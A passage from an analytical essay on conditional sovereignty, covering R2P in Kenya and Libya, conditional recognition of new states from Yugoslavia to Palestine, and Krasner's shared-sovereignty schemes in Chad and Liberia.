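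The two views differ in practice. If a government has forfeited its sovereignty, it has no clear basis for objecting to occupation, partition or invasion by a neighbour. Italy used much the same forfeiture argument about Ethiopia in 1935. Somebody would also have to decide when the government had earned its sovereignty back. If sovereignty persists, outsiders may do only what the Council has authorised, and the Charter still protects the state in every other respect.

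The 2005 text fits the view that sovereignty persists, because it leaves the primary responsibility with each state and ties collective action to the Charter. This limit matters because governments have used the language of protection to justify their own wars. When Russia invaded Georgia in 2008, Vladimir Putin invoked R2P on behalf of South Ossetians and Abkhazians. But R2P is a UN doctrine, so a state cannot make its own invasion an instance of R2P just by invoking it.

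### Kenya in 2008

Kenya's disputed presidential election of December 2007 set supporters of President Mwai Kibaki against those of his rival, Raila Odinga. More than a thousand people died in the violence that followed, and about 700,000 fled their homes. The government called the crisis a domestic concern. Neighbouring states, which had felt the effects almost immediately, disagreed, as did governments further away.

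At first the outside response was so disorganised that Kibaki could use it to avoid talks. The African Union then put Annan, by then a private citizen, in charge of mediation. He discouraged others from mediating so that neither side could seek better terms elsewhere. The talks covered ending the violence, helping the displaced, sharing power and reforming Kenya's institutions. In February 2008 Kibaki and Odinga agreed to govern together, with Odinga as prime minister.

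Annan called Kenya "a successful example of R2P at work". No UN resolution formally invoked the doctrine, but several UN officials did, including Deng, by then the Secretary-General's adviser on preventing genocide. The scholar Serena Sharma is more doubtful because outside powers had strategic reasons to keep Kenya stable. She regards it as an ideal case for R2P rather than a test of it. Mares replies that outsiders often have strategic interests but are rarely so united, so the new norm was probably part of the cause. This is plausible, but a single case is not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

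Kenya lost very little. It kept its recognition and its immunity from force, and its own leaders signed the settlement. The government mainly gave up its claim that the crisis concerned nobody else. Mediators had settled civil conflicts long before 2005. The outcome also depended on two leaders who were eventually willing to share power.

### Libya in 2011

In February 2011 Muammar Qaddafi's forces fired on protesters in Libya, and the uprising became a civil war. The Security Council imposed sanctions and referred the situation to the International Criminal Court. On 17 March, with Qaddafi's troops closing in on the rebel city of Benghazi, the Council adopted Resolution 1973 by ten votes to none, with Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstaining. The resolution reaffirmed Libya's sovereignty, authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians, established a no-fly zone and ruled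 out a foreign occupation force. South Africa voted in favour, and President Barack Obama spoke with President Jacob Zuma about the danger to civilians in Benghazi.

Air strikes stopped the advance on Benghazi within days, but the campaign lasted until the end of October. NATO took the rebels' side and treated the mandate as covering regime change, arguing that civilians would not be safe otherwise. Rebel fighters captured Qaddafi in October, and he died in their custody. Zuma and other South Africans felt betrayed. Libya later fell back into civil war, and the disorder helped destabilise Mali.

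NATO's argument had some force. When the government is itself the source of the danger, defeating it may be the only lasting protection, and "all necessary measures" is a broad phrase. But by the same reasoning, almost any mandate to protect people from their government would also allow overthrowing it, and South Africa had not thought it was voting for that.

The Council's other members could not have ended the mandate early without a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could have vetoed. The 2005 text has no procedure by which a state recovers its immunity, so in Libya, Qaddafi's government could not have regained it by stopping its attacks on civilians unless the intervening powers agreed.

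In November 2011 Brazil proposed a remedy called "responsibility while protecting". It asked governments to exhaust peaceful means first, to keep any use of force within the Council's mandate, and to make sure that an intervention did not cause more harm than it prevented. It also wanted the Council to monitor how states carried out its resolutions. Much of this revived the precautionary criteria of 2001, but Brazil added supervision during operations. Western governments objected to the fixed sequence of steps, which Brazil later softened. The Council never adopted the monitoring procedure.

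Opponents of later action could also use Libya as an argument. Russia cited it in October 2011, when Russia and China vetoed a draft resolution on Syria, though Russia might well have vetoed the resolution anyway because Syria's government was its ally. Critics such as Getachew and the political scientist Philip Cunliffe think R2P was always going to lead to regime change. Mares treats Libya as one use of the doctrine among several, and the Kenyan case supports that view. But the mediators in Kenya never needed the coercive power that NATO stretched in Libya, so their example does not remove the difficulty.

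### The doctrine in 2025 and 2026

Since 2011 the Security Council has not authorised another air campaign against a government to protect its people. On the doctrine's twentieth anniversary, in June 2025, Secretary-General António Guterres told member states that responses were often "too little, too late, inconsistent, or undermined by double standards", as Global Issues' *Responsibility to Protect* (2025) reported. When the debate resumed in July, some governments complained that the UN was exceeding its mandate, according to Inter Press Service's *Does the UN Overstep Its Responsibility to Protect Mandate?* (2025).

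The United Nations' *Sustained implementation of the responsibility to protect* (2026), Guterres's April report, repeats the test of paragraph 139 almost word for word, but most of it is about what governments can do at home, such as removing discrimination from their laws, setting up early warning systems and appointing officials to coordinate prevention. In the July debate, transcribed in the United Nations' *General Assembly* meeting record, Luxembourg's delegate said that more than 60 states had appointed such officials. These domestic measures are the part of the doctrine closest to Deng's original aim, and they don't threaten anyone's immunity.

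In that debate, on 6 July 2026, fifty states and two regional organisations spoke on behalf of 89 countries. Twenty speakers, representing 68 states, referred to Gaza and the Occupied Palestinian Territory when discussing double standards. Eighteen, representing 73 states and the European Union, discussed the Security Council, and most of them criticised its failure to act in time. These figures come from the *Summary of the 2026 UN General Assembly Plenary Meeting* (2026) by the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, which advocates the doctrine.

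Mexico and France asked the permanent members of the Security Council not to use the veto in cases of mass atrocity. Their initiative has 118 supporters, but it is voluntary, so a permanent member can still use its veto to protect an ally. The report of April 2026 also mentions the "Uniting for peace" procedure, which lets the General Assembly recommend measures when the Council is blocked. The Assembly cannot order states to carry them out.

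Most delegates supported R2P, though they wanted different things from it. Indonesia's delegate said that prevention comes through dialogue and development, "not coercion or unilateral sanctions", according to the United Nations' *Responsibility to Protect Begins at Home, Speakers Tell General Assembly*. Myanmar's delegate asked for a Chapter VII resolution on his own country, where more than 8,000 people had died since the military coup of 2021. Cuba's delegate rejected the doctrine and complained that there were no clear criteria for who decides when it applies. The 2005 text does name the Security Council as the body that decides, but it has no criteria for when a government is "manifestly failing", and the Council's members need not explain why they act in one case and not in another.

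Deng has meanwhile revised his own idea. In *When Sovereignty Fragments, Who Protects the People?*, Deng and Maiwen Ngalueth (2026) contrast his original concept, which was meant to strengthen states, with R2P, which put more emphasis on what outsiders should do when states fail. They think both assume too readily that one government is in charge. In Abyei, where they both come from, South Sudan and Sudan's two warring governments each back a separate administration, while UN peacekeepers provide what protection there is. According to Guterres's April report, more than 204 million people were living in areas that armed groups controlled or contested, or beyond the reach of state services, by the end of 2025.

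Deng and Ngalueth propose "human security as responsibility". States remain indispensable, but the legitimacy of every institution, from a village council to an international organisation, would depend on how well it protects the people it serves. Each would be responsible in proportion to its authority. They do not say who would measure this, or what an institution would lose by failing, so the proposal is a standard of legitimacy rather than a workable condition on sovereignty. It goes further than paragraph 139 by applying the same test to outsiders who intervene.

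## Recognising new states only if they meet standards

R2P does not affect the recognition of existing states. New states are easier to pressure because they don't yet have recognition and usually want it badly. The European Community set conditions for recognising the Yugoslav republics in 1991, and the United Nations tried a slower version of this in Kosovo. In 2025 several Western governments obtained promises of reform from the Palestinian leadership when they recognised Palestine.

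### Buchanan's case for a test of justice

The philosopher Allen Buchanan is the best-known defender of such a test. His argument rests on five premises:

1. Recognition gives a government power over people, because it brings a right to enforce rules on everyone in the territory without outside interference.
2. International law should aim at justice for all persons as well as peace among states. This is the starting point of Buchanan (2007), in *Justice, Legitimacy, and Self-Determination*, a book that first appeared in 2004.
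3. A government is morally justified in holding political power only if it protects at least the most basic human rights, and does so by means that respect those rights. Choe (2012), in *Just International Normative Structure*, calls this a strict standard and doubts that anyone could apply it.
4. States that recognise an unjust government help it to go on coercing its people, which makes them accomplices.
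5. New states have strong reasons to meet conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recognition brings them favourable trade terms, loans from the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, and an equal part in making international law.

As Green (2022) summarises his view in *Successful Secession and the Value of International Recognition*, Buchanan concludes that established states should recognise a new state only if it makes credible commitments to protect basic human rights and did not come into being through the violent or unlawful overthrow of a legitimate state. This separates the right to secede from the right to recognition. A persecuted group may be entitled to break away and set up its own government, but it would still have to give assurances about the minorities inside its new borders before other states recognised it.

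Chris Naticchia (2005), in *Recognizing States and Governments*, objects that if this test were applied seriously, too few states would be left to promote peace and justice. Buchanan's earlier version required some minimal form of democracy. By that standard, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Syria could not have helped carry out the UN sanctions against Iraq in 1990. Kuwait, which Iraq had invaded, would also have failed, since only about 3.5 per cent of its population could vote. In May 2004 African countries supplied 14,020 of the UN's 55,470 peacekeepers, but those that met even a weaker standard supplied only 2,574. Naticchia would instead recognise a state whenever cooperating with it is the best way to promote peace and justice, even if it is unjust now.

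In his 2004 book, Buchanan concedes that a new state need only make credible efforts towards justice, and that it can become democratic later if democracy is not yet feasible. He also applies the test only to future cases, because applying it to existing states would remove recognition from too many of them. Naticchia thinks Buchanan abandons his argument with this last concession, since it lets some very unjust states keep their rights while shutting out newcomers that may be better.

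Richard Caplan (2005), in *Europe and the Recognition of New States in Yugoslavia*, treats the same difficulty as a question of fairness. He asks whether new states, "and select new states at that", should have to meet requirements that established states never met and in many cases could not meet. He also asks whether some states may insist on standards that others do not share, and dictate how a new state applies them. Major powers have exploited such inequality for their own purposes before, though Caplan thinks the European Community's aims in Yugoslavia were less selfish.

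Exempting existing states weakens the fourth premise most. If recognising an unjust government makes others its accomplices, so does continuing to recognise one. The exemption doesn't undermine the fifth premise, because only new states still have recognition to gain. *Justice and Recognizing the Rights of States* instead proposes judging each of a state's rights separately, so that sovereignty comes in degrees. Others could then apply the same test to existing and new states. Otherwise, the case for testing only new states depends largely on whether the incentive of recognition works.

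### The European Community's conditions

By late 1991 Yugoslavia was at war and the Soviet Union was breaking up. Governments had until then mostly judged new states by the Montevideo criteria, including effective government. As Rich (1993), in *Recognition of States*, explains, this gave the Community too little influence over the Yugoslav crisis, in which it was the main mediator. On 16 December its twelve foreign ministers adopted guidelines for recognising new states in eastern Europe and the Soviet Union. The text, in the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 17 December 1991* (1991), required:

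- respect for the UN Charter and for two European agreements, the Helsinki Final Act and the Charter of Paris, especially on the rule of law, democracy and human rights;
- guarantees for ethnic and national groups and minorities;
- respect for all frontiers, which could change only peacefully and by agreement;
- acceptance of commitments on disarmament, nuclear non-proliferation and regional stability;
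- a commitment to settle disputes, including those over the division of the old state's property and obligations, by agreement or arbitration.

The ministers also ruled out recognising any entity that resulted from aggression. But they made the whole policy subject to "the political realities in each case", which left each government free to do as it liked. Green points out that the demand for democracy went further than what the United Nations requires of its own members.

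The Yugoslav republics faced additional conditions. They had a week, until 23 December, to apply, and they had to accept a draft convention prepared under Lord Carrington, the chairman of the Community's peace conference. Under the convention, a minority would receive a special status in areas where it formed the majority, with its own legislature, regional police force and schools, and a judiciary that reflected the local population. Krasner adds that each republic would have nominated one judge to a new human rights court, and Community members would have nominated one more than the republics combined. Each republic also had to guarantee that it had no territorial claims on a neighbouring Community state, which meant Italy or Greece, and would not use a name that implied one. The clause about names was included because Greece objected to "Macedonia", which is also the name of a Greek region.

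Some evidence supported the idea of autonomy. Caplan cites a study by the political scientist Ted Gurr, who found that autonomy agreements had reduced violence in seven of eleven communal conflicts between 1945 and 1990. But Caplan adds that a group may be less willing to accept such an arrangement when outsiders press it to.

The Soviet republics won recognition more easily. On 31 December the Community recognised eight of them after they gave assurances that they would meet the guidelines, and it recognised three more by the end of March. President George H. W. Bush instead recognised all the remaining republics in his Christmas address, but withheld diplomatic relations from six of them until they committed themselves to responsible security policies and democratic principles.

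### What the Badinter Commission found

The Community sent the Yugoslav applications to an arbitration commission of five senior constitutional judges, from France, Germany, Italy, Belgium and Spain. Robert Badinter, the president of France's Constitutional Council, chaired it. Serbia and Montenegro declined to apply, arguing that the Congress of Berlin had already recognised their statehood in 1878. The commission gave its opinions on the other four republics on 11 January 1992.

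| Republic | Finding | What the Community did |
|---|---|---|
| Slovenia | Met the conditions | Recognised it on 15 January 1992 |
| Croatia | Met them, except that its law did not fully provide the special status for minorities | Recognised it on 15 January 1992 |
| Macedonia | Met the conditions | Withheld recognition because of Greece's objection to the name |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | Had not shown that its peoples wanted independence, because it had held no referendum | Recognised it in April 1992, after a referendum |

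Croatia's president resolved the shortfall by writing to Badinter that he accepted the missing provisions in principle. Germany had already recognised Croatia and Slovenia on 19 December, four days before the deadline for applications, though it delayed upgrading its consulates to embassies until its partners were ready.

Macedonia had done more to satisfy the judges. On 6 January its parliament amended the constitution to state that the country had no territorial claims on its neighbours, and its foreign minister promised to refrain from hostile propaganda. The commission found that the name could not imply a territorial claim. The Community still refused recognition, and in June it said it would recognise the republic only under a name without the word "Macedonia". Rich says Greece had a de facto veto over Community policy. The republic joined the UN in 1993 under a provisional name, and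 the dispute ended only when it agreed in 2018 to become North Macedonia.

Bosnia held its referendum on 29 February and 1 March 1992. Turnout was 63.4 per cent and more than 99 per cent of voters chose independence, but most Bosnian Serbs, who made up about 31 per cent of the population, stayed away. The referendum satisfied the commission's request but did not show that all three of Bosnia's main peoples accepted the new state. The Community and the United States recognised Bosnia in early April even though its government did not control much of the territory. In May its president, Alija Izetbegović, said Bosnia could not protect its independence without foreign military aid. Under the older test of effective government, Macedonia would have qualified well before Bosnia.

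The commission's reasoning fitted poorly with the policy. In its first opinion, reproduced in Pellet's *The Opinions of the Badinter Arbitration Committee* (1992), it held that the existence of a state is a question of fact, which recognition merely acknowledges. On that view, a republic could become a state without accepting any minority provisions, and the Community was controlling access to diplomatic relations, international organisations and outside support rather than statehood itself. Such access matters a great deal to a weak new state, whatever its legal position.

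Pellet thought the judges had examined the applications rather indulgently. Woźnica (2025) asks whether the judges merely gave legal form to what Community governments already wanted. The opinion on Macedonia counts against that, since Greece did not want it. But the opinions were not binding, so governments could use the favourable ones and ignore the rest. A new state could meet every published condition and still not be recognised, which weakened the incentive that Buchanan's argument depends on.

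### Did recognition make the war worse?

Critics blame the policy for much of the later fighting. They argue that it encouraged other groups to seek independence, undermined Carrington's talks by giving away his main bargaining counter, and set off the war in Bosnia. Supporters had hoped that recognition would turn an internal conflict into one between states, which would make outside help easier to justify and might deter Belgrade.

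Caplan thinks the critics are mostly wrong. According to a 2007 Irenees review of his book, *Europe and the Recognition of New States in Yugoslavia*, he finds that the course of the wars in Croatia and Bosnia was largely independent of the Community's decisions. The republics were reacting to Serbia's attempt to recentralise Yugoslavia, and Belgrade opposed their departure for reasons that better minority laws would not have removed. Waiting longer would probably not have prevented the violence. Caplan faults the Community for not using the opportunities that recognition created. It could, for example, have threatened force to defend the states it had just recognised.

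This is persuasive on Croatia, where the war had begun months before recognition. Bosnia is harder to judge because large-scale fighting broke out there around the time of recognition. The Community and the United States had noticed that the disputed parts of Croatia became calmer after recognition and the creation of a UN force, and hoped recognition would have the same effect in Bosnia. It did not, but that does not prove that delaying recognition would have saved Bosnia. Nationalist Serbs there had been preparing their own state since 1991, and the Yugoslav army already had a substantial presence in the republic.

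### Why promises lapse after recognition

Krasner's observation that recognition is hard to withdraw can be put as a calculation. Suppose a government has promised to protect a minority. Let *C* be what it would give up by keeping the promise, *L* what it would lose if other states withdrew recognition, and *p* the chance that they would do so if it broke the promise. If nothing else matters to the government, it keeps the promise only if *p* × *L* is greater than *C*.

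Suppose, using invented numbers, that recognition is worth 100 to a new government and that breaking its promise would save it 5. If the chance of withdrawal is 1 per cent, the expected loss from breaking the promise is 0.01 × 100, or 1. The government therefore gains by breaking it, even though recognition is worth twenty times the saving. Keeping the promise would be the better choice only if the chance of withdrawal exceeded 5 per cent. That chance is usually tiny, because withdrawal would disrupt the recognising state's own trade, treaties and diplomacy, and punish a population that did not break the promise.

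Before recognition, the calculation is very different. If other governments will certainly refuse recognition until the applicant acts, it loses the full 100 by doing nothing, so it will gladly give up 5 to comply. Conditions therefore work best when they require things an applicant can complete before it is recognised. Macedonia, for example, changed its constitution within weeks. But a state has to keep treating its minorities well for decades, and on that condition the Community accepted a letter from Croatia's president.

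Croatia's promise did not last. In 1995 its army retook most of the territory held by rebel Serbs, at least 150,000 Serbs fled, and parliament suspended the main provisions on special status that September. No Community member withdrew recognition. The Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organisation, did not judge Croatia's record satisfactory until 2000, according to LSE's *How the Badinter Commission on Yugoslavia laid the roots for Crimea's secession*. The Albanians of Macedonia and the Serbs of Bosnia received little attention, according to the same article. The Croatian case is an imperfect test because the rebel Serbs had themselves rejected Croatian rule and driven out many Croats, but it shows how little recognition constrained the government once it had the military advantage.

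The same calculation applies to Krasner's exception, a promise with enough support at home. If breaking the promise in the example also lost the government 6 in support from voters or coalition partners, its expected loss would rise from 1 to 7. That is more than 5, so the government would keep its word even though foreigners would almost certainly do nothing. Outsiders might therefore achieve more by strengthening the groups that want a reform than by demanding another signed promise.

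Existing states can also withhold benefits other than recognition. The European Union postponed membership talks with Croatia in March 2005 because it was not cooperating fully with the UN war crimes tribunal, and opened them in October, after the prosecutor reported full cooperation. Caplan thinks conditional recognition works better when combined with conditional membership of regional organisations. But few would-be states outside Europe have a prospect comparable to EU membership.

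### Earned sovereignty and Kosovo

Earned sovereignty is meant to avoid the lapse by delaying statehood. The lawyers Paul Williams, Michael Scharf and James Hooper set out the approach in *Resolving Sovereignty-Based Conflicts* (2003) and found three elements common to such settlements. First, the old state and the territory, sometimes with an international body, divide the powers of government. The lawyers call this "shared sovereignty", a term Krasner uses differently. Outsiders then help the territory build institutions. Finally, a referendum or negotiation settles its status.

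Three elements are optional. Powers may pass to the territory in phases, each transfer may depend on the territory meeting benchmarks, and the new state may accept lasting limits, such as an international presence or a ban on joining another country. Benchmarks matter most to the incentive problem, because the territory has something to lose by missing them as long as its final status remains open. But this incentive requires those judging its progress to be willing to keep refusing, and the territory to believe that they will eventually agree.

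Kosovo was the hardest test. It was legally part of Yugoslavia but had been under UN administration since the war of 1999. Most of its people were Albanians who wanted independence, but Serbia insisted on keeping it. In April 2002 the head of the UN mission, Michael Steiner, told the Security Council that Kosovo should meet a set of benchmarks before anyone discussed its final status, a policy that became known as "standards before status". The eight standards covered functioning democratic institutions, the rule of law, freedom of movement, the return of displaced people and the rights of communities, the economy, property rights, dialogue with Belgrade, and the conduct of the Kosovo Protection Corps, a civil emergency force made up largely of former rebels.

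The standards were reasonable aims but a poor test. Several were matters of degree, and established states in the region also fell short of them. Kosovo's leaders did not control the courts or the police, for which the UN was still responsible. Belgrade could also hold up progress by refusing dialogue or discouraging Serbs from taking part in Kosovo's institutions. The policy had no date attached for more than a year, until the United States and its European partners proposed in November 2003 to hold a review in the middle of 2005. The UN published a detailed version of the standards the following month.

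On 17 March 2004, riots broke out in Kosovo after reports, never substantiated, that Serbs had caused the drowning of three Albanian boys. Over three days, crowds attacked Serbs, Roma and UN property across the territory. Nineteen people died, more than 900 were injured, and about 4,000 fled their homes. Rioters burned hundreds of houses and around thirty Orthodox churches and monasteries. Kosovo had badly failed to meet the standards on freedom of movement and the rights of communities.

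Annan, then UN Secretary-General, asked a Norwegian diplomat, Kai Eide, to review the policy. Eide reported in the summer of 2004 that "standards before status" lacked credibility. Albanians were frustrated by economic hardship and an uncertain future, and Serbs saw little improvement in their safety. He recommended focusing on a few urgent priorities, especially for minorities, and judged that, on balance, it was better to raise the question of status soon.

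Eide's second report, in October 2005, found that Kosovo had met the standards unevenly. It had made progress in creating institutions and passing laws, but much less in enforcing those laws, and few displaced Serbs had returned. He called the prospects for a multi-ethnic society grim. He still advised starting talks, because there would never be a good moment and waiting was unlikely to produce much more progress. The Security Council agreed later that month.

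Eide had a good case, since leaving two million people without a settled status was damaging in itself. But the decision also showed that those judging Kosovo's progress could not safely keep saying no. The riots made the risks of delay much clearer to outside governments, so some Albanians could conclude that violence had achieved more than compliance. They may have been only partly right, because the review date had been set before the riots and Eide also wanted more pressure on Kosovo's leaders to protect minorities.

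In March 2007 the UN's envoy for the talks, Martti Ahtisaari, recommended independence for Kosovo under international supervision. Serbia rejected the plan, and Russia's opposition kept the Security Council from endorsing it. Kosovo declared independence on 17 February 2008 and promised to carry out Ahtisaari's proposals for minorities. The United States and several European governments recognised it the next day, and others followed, though Russia, China and five EU members did not. Supervision ended in September 2012.

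Kosovo wrote most of Ahtisaari's guarantees, including reserved seats for Serbs in parliament, into its constitution and laws. It was slower with later commitments. In 2013 it agreed to set up an association of Serb-majority municipalities, but ten years later it had not done so. Governments that had recognised Kosovo kept recognising it and used other means to put pressure on it, such as the EU's restrictive measures of 2023.

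### Palestine in 2025

In September 2025 Britain, Canada, Australia, Portugal, France and several smaller European states recognised Palestine, bringing the total to more than 150 of the UN's 193 members. They did so during Israel's war against Hamas, which had controlled Gaza since 2007. The Palestinian Authority, led by President Mahmoud Abbas, governed only parts of the West Bank. As with Bosnia in 1992, these governments recognised a state that lacked effective control of its territory, hoping to keep a political settlement possible.

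Canada and Australia recognised Palestine after the Authority made commitments, without waiting for it to carry them out. Abbas promised Canada that he would reform the government, hold general elections in 2026 without Hamas, and keep the state demilitarised. Australia cited similar promises but delayed embassies and full diplomatic relations until there was more progress on reform, much as Bush had done with six of the Soviet republics. France also recognised Palestine at once, but President Emmanuel Macron said it would open an embassy only after a ceasefire and the release of the hostages Hamas had taken from Israel.

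Britain's condition was unusual because it applied to Israel. In July Prime Minister Keir Starmer announced that Britain would recognise Palestine in September unless Israel took substantive steps to end the crisis in Gaza, ruled out annexing the West Bank and committed to a lasting peace. Israel rejected these demands, and Britain recognised Palestine. Starmer also made separate demands of Hamas, but Hamas could not block recognition by refusing them.

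Other governments made recognition itself conditional. Belgium announced its support at the UN but postponed legal recognition until Hamas had released the last hostage and no longer had any part in governing Palestine. Singapore said it would recognise Palestine once it had an effective government that renounced terrorism and accepted Israel's right to exist. The Authority could not meet either country's conditions on its own. It did not hold the hostages and had no means of removing Hamas from Gaza, so the conditions gave it less incentive to reform than their wording suggests.

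A ceasefire began on 10 October 2025, and Hamas released the last living hostages three days later. American pressure on both sides explains the ceasefire and the releases much better than the recognitions do. In November Abbas and Macron announced a joint committee to help draft a Palestinian constitution, and in January 2026 the Palestinian mission in London became an embassy. Israel rejected the recognitions, and in December 2025 its security cabinet approved 19 more settlements in the West Bank.

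The promise to hold elections is the easiest to check. Palestinians last elected a president in 2005 and a parliament in 2006. But Canada set no penalty for missing an election, and now that it has granted recognition, it has little left to withhold except aid and closer relations. Australia held back more. Neither arrangement addresses Israel's control over movement in the West Bank or its control of East Jerusalem, where Palestinians need Israeli cooperation to hold an election.

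On 17 November 2025 the Security Council adopted Resolution 2803, which endorsed an American plan for Gaza, including a temporary outside administration. On statehood, the resolution returned to an approach much like "standards before status". Under its terms, conditions might be in place for a credible path to Palestinian self-determination and statehood once the Palestinian Authority had faithfully carried out its reforms and the rebuilding of Gaza had advanced. Britain and France, which had recognised the state of Palestine eight weeks earlier, voted for the resolution.

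## Shared sovereignty: foreign officials inside a state by agreement

Once other states have recognised a government, they have little left to withhold from it. In 2004 Krasner proposed a way to improve how already recognised governments rule. Such a government, hoping to govern its territory better, would sign an agreement letting outsiders exercise authority inside some of its institutions, such as a central bank or a court, for an indefinite period. It would use one part of its sovereignty, the right to make treaties, to give up some of another, its freedom from outside interference.

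### Krasner's proposal

Krasner thought the existing remedies were too weak. Foreign donors train judges and police and organise elections, but he found no systematic evidence that such help makes a decisive difference. He also didn't expect bad governments to reform on their own. In *Building Democracy After Conflict*, Krasner (2005) argued that their leaders have little reason to strike better bargains with their own people, because borders are fixed, states are rarely destroyed by force, and money keeps coming in from aid and raw materials.

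Some writers wanted to revive trusteeship, under which a territory would lose its legal sovereignty, perhaps for decades. Krasner expected both strong and weak states to reject this. The major powers would come under pressure to take charge of places they preferred to ignore, and developing countries would see a threat to their own sovereignty and a return of colonialism. In a longer 2004 article, *Sharing Sovereignty*, he still thought some places might need trusteeship in practice, though probably not in law. Shared sovereignty was easier to defend because the state would keep its recognition and its own government would sign the agreement.

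A government can sign an agreement and then ignore it, as the history of minority rights shows. Krasner therefore argued that shared sovereignty would succeed only if it became a self-enforcing equilibrium, in which people inside the country had their own reasons to keep the arrangement. He hoped that good results would create those reasons over time. If a commercial court with some foreign judges settled disputes fairly, for example, local businesses would come to depend on it and resist a politician who tried to close it.

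His most detailed design was for oil and minerals. The host government and the World Bank would set up a trust in a rich country with reliable courts, and each would appoint half of its directors. All revenue from a project would go into the trust's account, and a majority of the directors would have to approve every payment. The agreement would reserve much of the money for social programmes, though the government could choose between, say, health and education. A company that bypassed the account could face prosecution in its home country.

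Few rulers would volunteer for this, so Krasner suggested that the main importing countries ban oil and minerals from producers without a trust. Rulers would then have to choose between "getting nothing or getting something". His proposal still relied on consent, but it made refusal very expensive.

### The Ottoman debt council

Krasner drew on a nineteenth-century precedent. The Ottoman Empire began borrowing on international markets in the 1850s and by 1875 could not meet its foreign debts. In 1881 it agreed to create the Council of the Public Debt. Foreign creditors selected the members, one each from Germany, Austria, Italy and the Ottoman Empire, and one for Britain and Holland together. The council controlled several sources of revenue, including the salt and tobacco monopolies and the taxes on stamps and spirits.

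Krasner explains the arrangement by what each side stood to lose. The lenders directly controlled money that would repay them. The Ottoman government disliked having foreigners control part of its revenue, but it could not borrow without accepting them, and lenders would shut it out again if it broke the agreement. This threat deterred it from doing so as long as the empire needed new loans.

The debt council supports Krasner's equilibrium condition more than his hope of better government. It was meant to reassure creditors, and he offers no evidence that it improved life for the sultan's subjects. An arrangement can last because a weak government cannot borrow elsewhere, even if its people gain little.

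### Chad's oil money

Krasner described the Chad-Cameroon pipeline as an "anemic" modern example of shared sovereignty, because the outsiders could do little more than advise. Yet its revenue controls were stricter than almost any that a sovereign borrower had accepted. Chad was one of the poorest countries in the world, and it was landlocked, so exporting the oil in its south required a pipeline of more than 1,000 kilometres through Cameroon to the coast.

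The oil companies, led by Exxon, would not proceed without the World Bank. According to *Petroleum blues* (Gould and Winters 2012), they wanted protection against expropriation and against criticism from human rights and environmental groups. The Bank's money was only about 9 per cent of the project's original estimate of $3.7 billion. Its leverage came from being able to stop the project by staying out.

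In January 1999 Chad's parliament passed a revenue law that met the Bank's conditions. The Bank's own evaluators describe it in the Independent Evaluation Group's *The World Bank Group Program of Support for the Chad-Cameroon Petroleum Development* (2009). The companies would pay royalties and dividends into an escrow account in London, which the Bank had the power to freeze. After debt payments, every $100 of royalties would be divided as follows:

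- $10 for a Future Generations Fund, for the time when the oil ran out;
- $4.50 for the region that produced the oil;
- $72 for priority sectors such as health, education and roads;
- $13.50 for the government's general budget.

Taxes on the oil companies were outside the scheme, and they later became a substantial part of the government's oil income.

A nine-member oversight board, the Collège, had to approve spending from the oil account. Five members came from the state and four from civil society, including trade unions and religious groups. The board could not compel the government to act on its findings. A separate group of foreign experts could visit and make recommendations. The Bank had considered stronger controls but dropped them after members of its executive board objected, including those representing African states.

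President Idriss Déby weakened the Collège before much oil money arrived. An opposition boycott of the 2002 election gave his supporters 113 of the 155 seats in parliament, which chose two of the Collège's members. He put his brother-in-law in charge of the central bank, which also had a seat on the Collège, and in 2004 he breached the constitution by replacing the head of the supreme court. The Collège still produced a critical report that year, listing overpriced goods and contracts awarded without competitive bidding. Gould and Winters think the Collège's design depended on checks on presidential power that Chad did not have.

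Chad's bargaining position strengthened in July 2003, when the oil began to flow. Until then the companies could walk away, and the Bank could make them do so. By then they had spent billions of dollars on wells and a pipeline they could not move, and the government could threaten to shut them down. In *An Obsolescing Bargain in Chad*, Gould and Winters (2007) apply to this shift the theory that foreign investors have most leverage before they build and quickly lose it afterwards. High oil prices then increased Chad's advantage. Government revenue rose from about $112 million in 2000 to more than $2 billion in 2008, almost 90 per cent of it from oil, and oil income came to exceed all of Chad's foreign aid.

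Chad's government asked to change the law in 2005, when it was facing rebels and could not pay all its soldiers and civil servants. The World Bank urged it to give the arrangement more time. On 29 December Chad changed the law anyway. It abolished the Future Generations Fund, used its $36 million to cover the deficit, and added security to the priority sectors. On 6 January 2006 the Bank froze the escrow account, withheld new loans and suspended about $124 million in payments, as the Bretton Woods Project's *Bank freezes pipeline funds to Chad* (2006) reported.

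In April, rebels attacked the capital. Later that month the oil minister threatened to stop the oil within three days unless the Bank released the account or the companies paid the treasury $125 million. France and the United States, which wanted Chad stable, pressed the Bank to settle. The Bank released part of the money under an interim deal and signed a fuller agreement in July.

Gould and Winters call this a capitulation. The Independent Evaluation Group points out that the new spending target was stricter on paper, because the government promised 70 per cent of its whole budget to priority sectors, while the old law had covered only royalties and dividends. But the Bank had accepted the end of the Future Generations Fund, and the stricter target meant little now that the government was in a stronger position. Chad missed the target in 2007, spending about 58 per cent on those sectors,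 mainly because military spending rose sharply.

The escrow account had also become less secure. One person told the evaluators that the "lockbox turned out to be made of tissue paper". At the government's request, the oil companies stopped paying into the account for a time, and the Bank granted them a waiver.

In August 2008 the World Bank asked Chad to repay its pipeline-related loans early. By 5 September Chad had paid the outstanding $65.7 million, which was less than two weeks of government revenue that year. The Bank announced that the arrangements behind its involvement "were not working" (World Bank 2008). According to the International Crisis Group, the Bank's alternative was a long and uncertain dispute with Chad.

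The evaluators rated the programme unsatisfactory and mainly blamed the government's lack of commitment. Chad declined on all the major governance indicators they examined between 2000 and 2007. They concluded that oil prices had risen so much that companies would almost certainly have built the pipeline without the Bank, perhaps a year or two later. In that case Chad would probably have spent less on the priority sectors and protected the environment less well. This is a reasonable defence of the Bank's decision to take part. But military spending rose from about $14 million in 2000 to $315 million in 2009, so oil money helped Déby stay in power.

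Krasner's trust would have closed some of the gaps, especially by making companies answerable to courts abroad if they paid the government directly. It would not have prevented Chad from threatening to stop oil production. The Ottomans repeatedly needed their lenders, but Chad needed the World Bank much less after 2003 and no longer had enough reason to keep the agreement.

### Foreign signatures in Liberia

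Liberia tried a more intrusive system. After its civil war ended in 2003, an unelected transitional government took office, and donors found officials stealing revenue and awarding illegal contracts. Under threat of losing aid, the government agreed in September 2005 to the Governance and Economic Management Assistance Program (GEMAP). GEMAP gave foreign financial experts the power to co-sign spending at the finance ministry and at state enterprises running the port, the main airport, petroleum refining and forestry. The experts could refuse to sign payments that broke the rules or exceeded the budget.

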